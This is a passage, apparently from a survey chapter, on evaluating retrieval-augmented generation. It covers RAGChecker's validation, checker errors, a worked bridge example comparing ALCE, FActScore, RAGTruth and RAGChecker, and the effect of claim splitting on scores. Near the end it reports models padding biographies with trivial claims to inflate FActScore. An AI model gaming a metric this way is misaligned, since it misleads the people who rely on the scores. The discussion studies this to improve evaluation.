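
To validate RAGChecker, Ru and colleagues collected 280 pairs of responses, each from two of the eight systems answering the same question. The pairs cover all 28 possible combinations of systems in every domain. Two annotators compared the responses in each pair for correctness, completeness and overall quality, on a five-step scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". Their ratings were at most one step apart 91% of the time.

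The table shows how well differences in automatic scores matched these preferences. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. The table multiplies both by 100. The best competing metric was answer similarity from RAGAS, another evaluation toolkit. This metric turns the whole response and the reference answer into vectors and measures how close they are.

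| Judgment | RAGChecker: Pearson / Spearman | RAGAS answer similarity: Pearson / Spearman | Between annotators: Pearson / Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.7 / 47.0 | 41.1 / 43.2 | 63.7 / 59.2 |
| Completeness | 60.7 / 58.1 | 53.2 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 68.4 |
| Overall | 61.9 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 57.2 | 70.1 / 68.9 |

On overall quality, RAGChecker's Pearson correlation is 61.9 against 48.3, but its lead in rank correlation is under four points. On completeness, RAGAS has the higher rank correlation. With only 280 pairs, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance, so RAGChecker's advantage over a much simpler comparison is less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

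The annotation process may also have favoured RAGChecker. Next to each response, annotators saw a GPT-4 critique comparing it with the reference answer, and they were told to refer to this critique. Their preferences therefore partly reflect the reference answers, which RAGChecker also uses. Rival metrics that compare a response only with the question or the passages do not use these answers.

Nobody in this study judged whether a passage supported a claim, whether the retriever had found enough evidence, or whether the generator had copied irrelevant material. The validation therefore covers precision, recall and F1, but not the eight metrics for diagnosing the retriever and generator. RAGAS's faithfulness metric correlated at only 7.8 with overall preference, but a response can be faithful to passages that don't answer the question, so the low correlation doesn't show that the metric measures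 faithfulness badly. Ru and colleagues did not report the same correlation for RAGChecker's faithfulness metric.

A later test at the telecoms company Orange supports RAGChecker's overall metrics more strongly but raises doubts about a diagnostic one. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) scored one system's answers to 96 French questions about the company's business. Two colleagues rated each answer from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.85. RAGChecker's overall metrics, especially recall, correlated very strongly with the average rating. Faithfulness and hallucination metrics correlated weakly with it, which Brabant expected because they do not use the reference answer.

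Claim recall is supposed to measure the retriever, but it correlated surprisingly well with ratings of the final answers, at close to 0.7. A direct measure of retrieval, the share of words in the hand-picked evidence that the retriever returned, correlated at only 0.35. Brabant suspects that claim recall also reflects how easy a question is. Easy questions tend to get good answers and may also have reference claims that are easy to find in the passages. A metric that measured only question difficulty would correlate with human ratings but be useless for comparing two systems, since both would get the same score.

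Ru and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing responses to the same question. Applying this design to claim recall would require people to compare the passages from two retrievers. Brabant recommends testing metrics on at least two systems for the same reason.

### Supported claims that count as noise

RAGChecker treats a response claim as incorrect if the reference answer does not entail it. But a reference answer can fully answer the question and still leave out true, useful information. If a user asks when a library closes, and the assistant gives the correct time and adds the weekday hours from a retrieved timetable, RAGChecker may count the added hours as noise, even though they are true and the timetable supports them.

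This could explain much of the noise in the 2024 results. Nearly half of the passages BM25 retrieved were irrelevant, but noise from relevant passages was over six times as common in GPT-4's responses as noise from irrelevant ones. Ru and colleagues attribute the difference to generators relying too heavily on relevant passages. But a passage that contains part of the answer is also likely to contain other facts on the same subject, which a good response might include. The averages don't show how many of the "noise" claims are wrong, so someone would have to read a sample of them to find out.

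This category can be large for financial questions. In *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues (2025) used RAGChecker to compare twelve systems on 150 questions about company filings. One system had a recall of 70.3%, a precision of 43.0% and a hallucination rate of 14.3%. Subtracting the precision and hallucination rate from 100% leaves about 43% of its claims, which had support in the passages but were missing from the reference answers. Many of the questions require calculations, and a response that lists the figures behind a ratio will lose precision if the reference answer gives only the result.

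The same system's claim recall was 48.2%, far below its recall. At least 22% of the reference claims therefore appeared in the responses although the checker found no support for them in the passages. Some figures may have come from the generator's training data. The generator may also have calculated correct results from retrieved numbers, and the checker may have marked them as unsupported. Such results would count as self-knowledge and lower claim recall, even though the retriever had found everything needed.

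Dadopoulos and colleagues conclude that gains in claim recall and context precision consistently led to better answers, but their results do not support this for claim recall. The system with the highest F1 (44.4) had a claim recall of 42.3%, while the simplest system had a higher claim recall (45.9%) and a lower F1 (32.9). Across all twelve systems, the correlation between claim recall and F1 is only about 0.1. Dadopoulos and colleagues also recommend that accountants or financial analysts check the answers by hand in future work.

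RAGChecker's dependence on reference answers also limits where developers can use it. Without a reference answer, they can calculate only one of its eleven metrics, faithfulness. Real users' questions rarely come with reference answers, so developers usually have to test a live system on a separate set of questions. *RAGXplain* (2025) reports the same limit in its own tool, which turns evaluation scores into advice. When no reference answer exists, the tool skips its metrics for factual accuracy and for how much of the necessary evidence the retriever found.

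### Reference answers written by GPT-4

Most of the source datasets had short answers, whereas modern chatbots usually give longer ones. Ru and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 the short answers and their supporting passages and asked it to write longer answers. They did this for novels and for six of the seven domains from the RobustQA dataset, which together account for 3,280 of the 4,162 questions (79%). They used RefChecker to discard any long answer with a claim that the passages did not entail.

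This check makes invented facts less likely but does not test completeness, so a long answer can leave out an important point and still pass. Through this check, RefChecker helped choose the reference answers. It also judged the responses against them, so some of its mistakes may affect both steps.

The version of GPT-4 that wrote these reference answers was also one of the four generators tested, so it might have an advantage if its own answers include details similar to those in the reference answers. The results are consistent with a small advantage. With E5-Mistral as the retriever, GPT-4's F1 was on average 2.9 points higher than Llama3-70B's in the seven domains with lengthened answers, but 1.5 points higher in biomedicine and Wikipedia, where people wrote the reference answers. With BM25, the leads were 4.6 and 2.9 points. However, GPT-4 may simply be better at the subjects in the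 seven domains, and two comparison domains are too few to rule that out.

### Errors by the checker

Every RAGChecker metric depends on the checker's verdicts. Hu and colleagues tested RefChecker on 2,100 responses from seven models, with human labels for 11,000 claims, in three settings: no supplied text, retrieved web pages that may contain irrelevant material, and a clean source text. Ru and colleagues later ran the Llama3-70B version on the same benchmark. Its accuracy was 91.9% with no supplied text, where the checker compared claims with a Wikipedia paragraph, and 78.4% with clean source texts. Accuracy was lowest, at 71.8%, with retrieved web pages, the setting closest to RAG.

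An error rate of 28% is much larger than most of the differences between the eight systems. These errors may partly cancel out when averaged, as they did for FActScore's judges, but they could also favour one system.

Extracting claims seems to cause fewer problems than checking them, although different extractors can produce different claims from the same text. In a sample of 30 responses, people judged 98.2% of the claims GPT-4 extracted to be accurate and found that it had captured 92.2% of the claims it should have.

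Checkers can also rely on knowledge from training instead of the text they are given. Hu and colleagues found that Claude 2 often marked a claim as contradicted when the text did not mention it, while other checkers sometimes accepted such claims as supported. In RAGChecker, wrongly accepting such a claim would count self-knowledge or hallucination as supported by the passages, making the generator look more faithful than it was.

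RefChecker distinguishes claims that a text contradicts from claims it does not address, but RAGChecker treats them the same. A wrong dosage and a harmless extra detail can therefore have the same effect on precision. Ru and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest penalizing the two kinds of claim differently.

Two later tools keep the labels separate. *MRAG-Suite* (2025) extends claim checking to systems that retrieve images as well as text. Its checker compares each claim with up to three images and three passages. It labels the claim supported if any one of them entails it, and contradicted only if none entails it and at least one contradicts it. If the passages included both the library's old and new opening hours, a claim giving the old closing time would be labelled supported, and the label would not show the conflict.

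*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) also checks medical claims against a knowledge graph, a database of relations between drugs, diseases and other entities. In the paper's example, the retrieved text does not mention Reye's syndrome, so it appears to support the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The graph check lowers the claim's score enough for the claim to be rejected.

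The checking models have difficulty separating the labels. The combined checker that Ji and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 95.0 for claims the text did not address, but only 41.3 for contradictions, measured against labels from GPT-4.1. The graph can also add mistakes. When it covered 62.7% of the necessary entities, the measured hallucination rate rose from 29.2% to 34.2%, apparently because the program treated gaps in the graph as evidence against a claim. When it covered 94.2%, the rate fell to 25.2%.

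The human test of this method is hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues report that when the graph changed a claim's verdict between supported and unsupported, people agreed with the new verdict 69.8% of the time and with the old one 63.4%. These shares should not add up to more than 100%, because a person's label can match only one of two opposite verdicts.

For the same responses to one set of consumer health questions, MedRAGChecker measured faithfulness at 82.5%, RAGAS at 74.9% and RAGChecker at 70.8%. On questions about research papers, the three scores were within 2.3 points of each other. The hallucination rates from MedRAGChecker and RAGChecker are not comparable, because MedRAGChecker counts only contradicted claims, while RAGChecker counts claims that neither the passages nor the reference answer entail.

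### From diagnosis to repair

Ru and colleagues also changed common settings to see whether the metrics could guide improvements. They tested three of the systems on questions about writing, finance and AI research.

| Change | Claim recall | Faithfulness | Noise sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 20 passages | 61.5 → 77.6 | 88.1 → 92.2 | 34.0 → 35.4 | 51.7 → 53.4 |
| From 150 to 300 tokens per passage | 70.3 → 77.6 | 91.2 → 92.2 | 34.5 → 35.4 | 52.6 → 53.4 |

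Supplying four times as many passages raised claim recall by 16 points but F1 by less than 2 points. Increasing the overlap between neighbouring passages made little difference, because the retriever mostly returned more copies of the same information.

They then prompted the generators to stay faithful to the passages, use as much relevant information as possible and watch for errors in the documents. Context utilization rose from 59.2% to 63.7% and faithfulness from 92.2% to 93.6%, but noise sensitivity rose too, from 35.4% to 38.1%. Ru and colleagues advise developers to decide which of these matters most for their users, since one prompt is unlikely to improve all three.

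Even a correct diagnosis may leave several possible repairs. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) argue in *RECTIFY* that evaluators such as RAGChecker find failures but rarely help developers decide what to change. Their tool sorts failures into 23 types, each with a suggested repair for the developer to approve, and can rerun the affected questions afterwards. It uses scores from RAGVue rather than RAGChecker.

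In a test on 100 synthetic questions, Murugaraj and colleagues found 16 failures with BM25 that needed repair. Seven involved irrelevant passages, and for these the tool suggests reranking. In three, the retriever found evidence for only some parts of the question, and the tool suggests retrieving more passages. In the other six, the generator had the evidence but did not use it, which calls for a different prompt. RAGChecker's metrics can separate the last group from the first two, but a developer still has to read the failed cases to choose between reranking and retrieving more.

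## One answer scored by all four measures

The four measures can give opposite results for the same statement because they compare it with different texts. The answer below, invented for this example, is short enough to score by hand. It contains an error copied from a passage, an error the model introduced, and a true statement that no passage supports.

### The Harlow Bridge

Suppose someone asks an assistant about the Harlow Bridge, and the retriever returns three passages with that title. Passage 1 gives the opening year as 1931 and the designer as Ada Finch. Passage 2 gives the length as 900 metres, but the bridge is actually 600 metres long. Passage 3 gives the cost as £2 million.

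The assistant replies in three sentences:

| Sentence | Passages cited |
|---|---|
| The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931 and was designed by Ada Finch. | 1 and 3 |
| It is 900 metres long. | 2 |
| It cost £3 million and replaced a ferry. | 3 |

The reference answer contains four claims: the bridge opened in 1931, Ada Finch designed it, it is 600 metres long, and it replaced a ferry. An encyclopedia gives the same facts and adds that the bridge cost £2 million.

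The response makes five claims, which compare with these texts as follows:

| Claim in the response | Retrieved passages | Reference answer | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | Support | Supports | Supports |
| Designed by Ada Finch | Support | Supports | Supports |
| 900 metres long | Support | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| Cost £3 million | Contradict | Silent | Contradicts |
| Replaced a ferry | Silent | Supports | Supports |

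The scores below assume that every tool finds these five claims and that no judge makes a mistake.

### Working out the scores

ALCE compares each sentence with the passages it cites. Passages 1 and 3 together imply the first sentence, and passage 2 implies the second. Passage 3 does not imply the last sentence, because it gives a different cost and does not mention a ferry. Citation recall is therefore 2/3.

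Citation precision is 2/4, because two of the response's four citations count. Passage 1 alone implies the first sentence, and passage 2 implies the second. The first sentence's citation of passage 3 is irrelevant under ALCE's rule, because passage 3 does not imply the sentence and passage 1 still does without it. The last sentence's citation of passage 3 does not count either, because that sentence is unsupported.

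If ALCE scored correctness as it does on ASQA, the result would be 3/4, because the response contains "1931", "Ada Finch" and "ferry" but not "600 metres". The wrong cost would not affect this score.

FActScore ignores the citations and compares the five claims with the encyclopedia. The encyclopedia supports three of them (the year, the designer and the ferry), so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Min and colleagues' software would report a lower score by default because it penalizes responses with fewer than ten facts. Users can switch this penalty off, and the software also returns the score without it.

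A RAGTruth annotator would compare the response with all three passages and mark two spans. The annotator would label "£3 million" a conflict with passage 3 and "replaced a ferry" baseless information, adding the implicit_true flag to the second because it may be true. Niu and colleagues give similar examples, including a response that names a local officer and one that says a restaurant takes credit cards, when the supplied text doesn't mention these details.

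RAGTruth has no official score for a single response, but Niu and colleagues compare models by the number of hallucinated spans per hundred words. The Harlow Bridge response has two spans in 25 words, a density of 8. In their question-answering task, GPT-4 had a density of 0.06 and Mistral-7B had 0.59, so this response is far worse than a typical one. Ignoring spans with the implicit_true flag would leave one span and a density of 4.

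RAGChecker produces the most numbers:

| Metric | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Response claims in the reference answer: year, designer, ferry | 3/5 |
| Recall | Reference claims in the response: year, designer, ferry | 3/4 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.67 |
| Claim recall | Reference claims in the passages: year, designer | 2/4 |
| Context precision | Passages containing a reference claim: passage 1 | 1/3 |
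| Faithfulness | Response claims in the passages: year, designer, 900 metres | 3/5 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | None | 0/5 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | 900 metres | 1/5 |
| Hallucination | £3 million | 1/5 |
| Self-knowledge | Ferry | 1/5 |
| Context utilization | Retrieved reference claims that the response includes: year, designer | 2/2 |

### A misleading diagnosis

A developer who read only these numbers would probably blame the retriever, because the passages contain only half of the reference claims and context utilization is perfect.

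This conclusion is reasonable for the ferry, since none of the passages mentions it, though the retriever could still be working correctly if no document in the collection mentions it either. The conclusion is wrong for the length, because the retriever found a passage on the right subject but the passage contains an error. RAGChecker classes that passage as irrelevant because it entails no reference claim, and so counts the wrong length as noise from an irrelevant passage. The developer needs to correct the document, since a better retriever might return it again.

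Passage 3 is accurate and about the bridge, but it also counts as irrelevant because the reference answer leaves out the cost. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that their retriever metrics are less informative than their generator metrics.

The perfect context utilization score also hides a fault in the generator. The model received the correct cost and changed it, but context utilization covers only claims in the reference answer. RAGChecker counts the mistake as hallucination, just as it would count a cost the model had invented without any passage on the subject. A RAGTruth annotator would label the changed cost a conflict, so the developer would know that the model had received the right figure.

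### Supported but false, true but unsupported

The wrong length matches the passages, so its sentence raises ALCE's citation scores, a RAGTruth annotator leaves it unmarked, and RAGChecker counts it as faithful. Because the length is false, it lowers both FActScore and RAGChecker's precision. The results are reversed for the claim about the ferry, which is true but not supported by the passages.

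Gao and colleagues say they put citation recall ahead of precision because it implies "a well-supported and truthful answer". The second sentence of the response is fully supported but false, so their reasoning holds only when the passages are accurate.

Small changes to the response make the disagreement clearer. Each row below except the last changes part of the response and leaves the rest and its citations the same. The last row keeps only the first sentence. The FActScore column uses the encyclopedia.

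| Version of the response | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | FActScore | RAGTruth spans | RAGChecker F1 | RAGChecker faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2/3 | 2/4 | 3/5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3/5 |
| 600 metres instead of 900 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 3 | 0.89 | 2/5 |
| £2 million instead of £3 million | 2/3 | 2/4 | 4/5 | 1 | 0.67 | 4/5 |
| No mention of the ferry | 2/3 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 1 | 0.50 | 3/4 |
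| First sentence only | 1/1 | 1/2 | 2/2 | 0 | 0.67 | 2/2 |

If the model gives the true length from parametric memory, FActScore and RAGChecker's F1 rise, while both ALCE scores and faithfulness fall. A RAGTruth annotator would mark "600 metres" as a third span. The implicit_true flag would not apply, because it is for statements that the supplied text does not mention, and passage 2 gives a length. A reader who needs the bridge's length is better off with this answer, but a company that wants strict faithfulness may prefer the original answer and correct the faulty document.

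Correcting the cost to £2 million improves the answer, because both the encyclopedia and passage 3 give that figure. FActScore rises and one RAGTruth span disappears, but neither ALCE score changes, because the same sentence still mentions the ferry and a single unsupported detail is enough to fail it.

A judge that gave credit for partial support would score the corrected sentence higher. For the 2025 edition of TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, human assessors compared answer sentences with the passages they cited. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) says they could grade a citation as partial support if the passage backed only some of the sentence. The citation to passage 3 would earn that grade once the response gave the right cost. If partial support were worth half a point, citation recall would rise from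 0.67 to 0.83. The original sentence would gain nothing, because passage 3 supports neither half of it.

RAGChecker's F1 also stays the same when the response corrects the cost. The corrected claim is true and supported, but the reference answer leaves out the cost, so RAGChecker only reclassifies the claim from hallucination to irrelevant noise.

*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* describes this side effect in its own metrics. It treats the effect as a possible limitation when scoring information in general, but as a definite fault when scoring citations. A citation is good if its source supports the claim, whether or not the claim was worth including. The alternative is to check the response against the source documents on the topic, which takes more computing.

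### The penalty for background knowledge

Deleting the true claim about the ferry lowers FActScore from 0.60 to 0.50 but raises faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.75. A developer who optimized for faithfulness alone would therefore teach the model to leave out correct background information.

The same effect can make human writers look less accurate than models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares summaries by people with summaries by five models, averaging the results of four claim-checking tools, including FActScore and VeriScore. When the tools could use only the source document, all five models scored higher than the people, whose score was 0.052 below the models' average. When the tools could also use evidence from the web, the human score on the SciNews dataset recovered to about the level of the other four datasets. The human writers had added legitimate background that was not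 in the source, and the source-only check had counted it as error.

One way to spare such statements is to penalize only contradictions, as the evaluation toolkit DeepEval does when it measures faithfulness. Under this rule, the claim about the ferry would pass, and four of the five claims about the bridge would be acceptable, including the one that gives the wrong length.

However, this rule doesn't penalize a model for inventing claims about anything the passages don't discuss. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports DeepEval faithfulness scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for systems that retrieved passages. A model with no passages scored 0.978, because there was no text for it to contradict. Under the same rule, the Harlow Bridge response would score 5/5 if the retriever had returned nothing.

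### Changing the text that counts as evidence

FActScore's formula works with any knowledge source. If the three passages replace the encyclopedia, the score is still 3/5, but the wrong length now counts as supported and the ferry does not. The two totals alone don't show that changing the source changed which facts were supported.

FActScore, RAGChecker's faithfulness and RAGChecker's precision all measure the share of a response's claims that a text supports, and they differ only in which text they use. FActScore is the same calculation as faithfulness when its source is the retrieved passages, and the same as precision when its source is the reference answer.

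Min and colleagues made this dependence part of their definition. They reject the idea of a single global truth and argue that a statement should be judged against a source its users consider reliable. Their software checks claims against an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia unless the user supplies another collection. A developer could supply the whole collection that the retriever searches. The claim about the ferry would then pass if any document mentioned it, even one the retriever had missed, so the result could still differ from faithfulness.

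Combining sources does not solve the problem. If a judge accepted any claim supported by either the encyclopedia or a passage, the response would score 4/5, because the encyclopedia supports the ferry claim and passage 2 supports the wrong length. Adding evidence lets the judge accept more true claims, but it can also lead the judge to accept false ones if any of the added texts contains an error.

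Changing the source can also change the totals for real answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tests methods meant to make models more accurate. It uses the same judge to check claims in biographies generated with these methods, first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For methods that produced long responses, precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia than with the web. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did.

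The change also affected which methods seemed to work. FactGRPO and FLAME scored below the original model when the judge used the web but above it when the judge used Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. KnowRL remained significantly below the original model. The reversals probably occurred because some methods lead a model to write more of the facts that an encyclopedia tends to include, so their scores drop less when the judge can use only Wikipedia. A developer who reported only one of the two comparisons could therefore recommend or reject FactGRPO depending on which one they chose.

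Even a large fixed collection can be less complete than a live search. *VeriFact* (2025) supplies a set of web pages for checking answers without a search engine. For responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the set averaged about 1,730 websites per response. The researchers checked more than 22,000 facts against both the supplied pages and Google Search, and the judge consistently left a larger share undecided when it used the supplied pages. They consider the pages a practical substitute but recommend live search when an evaluation needs the greatest precision and completeness. An undecided fact, like the one about the ferry in the bridge example, may be true, but the evidence provided is not enough to tell.

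### The measures side by side

The table compares the measures as their developers defined them. "Unsupported" here means that the retrieved passages do not support the claim.

| | ALCE (citation scores) | FActScore | RAGTruth | RAGChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit checked | Sentence, and each of its citations | Atomic fact | Any stretch of words | Claim, in both the response and the reference answer |
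| Text it is checked against | Passages that the sentence cites | Outside knowledge source | All the text the model received | Reference answer and all retrieved passages |
| Judge | Entailment model | People, or a language model with retrieved evidence | People, whose marks detectors try to reproduce | Language model |
| Reference answer needed | No, only for the separate correctness score | No | No | Yes, except for faithfulness |
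| True but unsupported claim | The whole sentence fails | Correct if the knowledge source supports it | Marked as an error, with an optional flag | Self-knowledge if the reference answer contains it, otherwise hallucination |
| Omissions | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | Lower recall |
| Citations matter | Yes | No | No | No |

Without its citations, the same response's ALCE citation recall would have fallen from 2/3 to 0, but its results on the other three measures would not have changed. Those three measures therefore do not measure whether readers can check the answer through its citations.

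How a measure treats omissions matters most when developers use its score to choose between models. The shortest version of the bridge response gives only the opening year and the designer. It gets full marks for ALCE recall, FActScore and faithfulness, and has no hallucinated spans, although it leaves out the length, the cost and the ferry. Of the measures in the table, only RAGChecker's recall reflects the omissions, falling from 3/4 to 2/4. Precision rises from 3/5 to 2/2, so F1 stays at 0.67. A developer who looked only at F1 would consider the two responses equally good and miss that the longer one has more information but also contains errors.

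*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tests how much this matters on explanations of Formula One race strategy and on weather reports. In both fields the researchers could list every relevant fact from the underlying data, which is rarely possible for open questions. Measures based on precision alone favoured models that said little. When the score also required coverage of the relevant facts, the ranking reversed in both fields.

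## How splitting text into claims changes the score

FActScore and RAGChecker count claims, so their scores depend on how a program divides the text into claims. The Harlow Bridge example assumed that every tool finds the same five claims, but real tools often split the same sentence into different numbers of claims, partly because there is no agreed definition of a single claim.

### What counts as atomic

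Min and colleagues define an atomic fact as a short statement with one piece of information, but this definition does not specify what counts as one piece. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986." A program could keep this sentence whole or split it into three claims, one each for the medal, the event and the year.

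*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition based on Bertrand Russell's theory of logical atomism. It defines an atomic claim as one that gives a single property of a thing or a single relation between two things. By this definition, "suspenseful and thrilling films" contains two claims. Existing methods split text much less finely. Given a sentence saying that Alfred Hitchcock died on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California, none of the tested methods separated the city from the state or produced a claim saying only that Hitchcock had died.

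*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Russell but requires more of an atomic claim, which must be indivisible, keep the original meaning, be worth verifying and make sense without its context. These requirements can conflict. For example, "She won a medal" is hard to divide, but it needs a name and an event to make sense alone, and adding them makes it possible to divide.

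Annotators applied this definition to 500 Chinese answers and found 4,956 claims. GPT-3.5, given three worked examples in its prompt, had an F1 of 11.1 for reproducing the annotators' exact claims and 36.1 when close paraphrases counted. A small Llama model fine-tuned on 350 of the answers scored 41.1 and 65.7. Much of GPT-3.5's disagreement with the annotators therefore probably came from splitting text by a different convention, which a model can learn from examples.

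People and models disagree less when compared only on how many claims they find. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators found different numbers of claims in 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT found more in 48 of those 66.

### The same biographies under seven methods

Wanner and colleagues tested how the splitting method affects FActScore by changing only that method and keeping the text and the judge the same. They used the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected, 500 from each of twelve language models.

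Five of the seven methods are prompts with worked examples. One of these prompts comes from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, and another uses examples split by hand according to Russell's definition. The sixth method adds a grammatical analysis of the sentence to the prompt. The seventh extracts claims with a grammar-based program and uses a language model only to make them readable.

"A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition" also introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that are supported by the sentences they were split from. It measures the splitting, regardless of whether the claims are true.

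| Splitting method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Prompt to split "as much as possible" | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| Grammar-based program | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3 |
| Russell-based prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 |

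Splitting text with the grammar-based program gives by far the lowest FActScore, partly because the program produces claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Wikipedia is unlikely to state this, so the judge rejects it, and the program's error lowers the score of the language model that wrote the biography.

Among the other six methods, the average FActScore varies by only 2.3 points. The WiCE and Russell-based prompts both average 33.0, although one produces more than twice as many claims as the other. Scores for individual models vary more. GPT-4's biographies score 56.1 with one prompt and 51.1 with another. The choice of prompt can also reverse the order of models with close scores. Vicuna-7B is 1.1 points ahead of Vicuna-13B under FActScore's prompt, but 0.8 points behind under the version with fewer examples.

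Wanner and colleagues prefer the Russell-based prompt because its DecompScore is the highest. *DecMetrics* (2025) argues that counting supported claims ignores overlap between them and doesn't test whether they cover the whole text. A program that listed every claim twice would double its DecompScore. The high score does show that the Russell-based prompt divides text finely without inventing much, since the original sentences supported 96% of its claims.

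A safer recommendation from the same study is to discard any claim that the original sentence does not support before checking the rest. With FActScore's prompt, this raised the average score from 35.3 to 38.0, a larger change than switching between any two of the six prompt-based methods made.

### Claims that lose their subject

Splitting can also change what a claim appears to mean. Gunjal and Durrett's sentence about the medallist might come from a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Once a program separates the sentence from the biography, it is unclear who "she" is. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a page about another Ann Jansson who did win a medal would lead the judge to accept a false claim about the footballer.

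Adding the missing information is called decontextualization. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) tested its effect on the same biographies, using the Russell-based prompt. The average FActScore rose from 33.0 to 46.0 when a language model added context to each claim after splitting. This 13-point rise is much larger than the differences between splitting prompts, even though FActScore already gives the judge the name of the biography's subject.

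Adding context to a claim can change the verdict in either direction. The judge rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the claim when it named Susan Sarandon. It accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected the claim that Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote for the newspaper of Wesleyan University. In one comparison, added context turned about 16% of all claims from rejected to accepted and about 3% from accepted to rejected. The researchers examined individual cases but did not compare the new totals with human labels, so the higher score may not be more accurate.

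### Molecular facts

Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular facts", which have just enough context to identify their subject. A molecular fact must mean the same alone as it did in the original text, with as little added context as possible. When several wordings would work, the best is the one that the most documents would fully support. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is therefore better than a version with her date of birth and club, because many pages about her would not include those details.

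The method first prompts GPT-4 to check, from its own knowledge, whether several people share the name and, if so, what kind of detail would distinguish them, such as profession or year of birth. GPT-4 then rewrites the claim with that detail.

The method was tested on 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person.

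| Version of the claim | Average words | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, no added context | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's rewriting | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Simple prompt to add context | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |

All three ways of adding context helped, and the simple prompt gave the highest overall accuracy. The judge did best on unsupported claims when it used molecular facts, but it still got most of those claims wrong. The main argument for molecular facts is that they add less unnecessary detail. People who inspected 25 claims from each method found 52% of the molecular versions both clear and minimal, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for the simple prompt. With only 25 claims per method, this comparison can show that a large difference exists but can't measure its size precisely.

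### When added context causes errors

When a program adds detail to a claim, the judge has more to check. Suppose it turns "The album was released in 2018" into "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the source supports the year but not the description of the album as a compilation, the judge may reject the claim even though the date is correct.

Gunjal and Durrett measured this risk with articles that a language model wrote to support every fact in a response except one. They looked for claims that failed only because decontextualization had added the fact the article left out. After a manual check, they found that unnecessary context had caused this failure in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's rewriting and 9.6% with the simple prompt. At those rates, biographies with 33 claims each would average about one such error in every two biographies with SAFE's rewriting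 and about three per biography with the simple prompt.

The added context can also be false. In an example from *DnDScore*, a program expanded "He began his wrestling career" to name the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but also gave him another wrestler's real name. The judge accepted the original claim and rejected the expanded one.

DnDScore gives the judge both versions, with instructions to use the longer one for context and check only the shorter one. The judge accepted the claim about Guerrera. But the average DnDScore for the same biographies still ranged from 41.5 to 61.5, depending on the order of splitting and adding context and on what the judge received as context.

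### Raising the score with trivial claims

The original Harlow Bridge response has five claims, and the encyclopedia supports three, for a FActScore of 3/5, or 0.60. Suppose a program splits the claim that Ada Finch designed the bridge into four:

- Ada Finch designed the Harlow Bridge.
- The Harlow Bridge is a bridge.
- The Harlow Bridge had a designer.
- Ada Finch was a designer.

The response's text has not changed, but it now counts as eight claims, six of them supported, and scores 6/8, or 0.75. If the program had instead listed each of the two false claims twice, the score would have been 3/7, or 0.43.

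A language model can exploit the same weakness by writing trivial claims itself. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to restate an obvious fact about the footballer Adil Rami. It wrote that he was a professional football player, part of a squad and a player in a league, so one fact could earn credit three times. They then fine-tuned two models to write uninformative or repetitive biographies.

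Core, their remedy, selects claims after splitting and before checking. It never selects two claims if one implies the other, which removes repetition. To remove trivial claims, it starts with statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "this person exists", and estimates how likely each claim is given those statements:

weight = −log P(claim | trivial statements)

A claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of about 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core discards claims that the trivial statements already imply, then selects the compatible set with the greatest total weight. The score is the share of the selected claims that the source supports.

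| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
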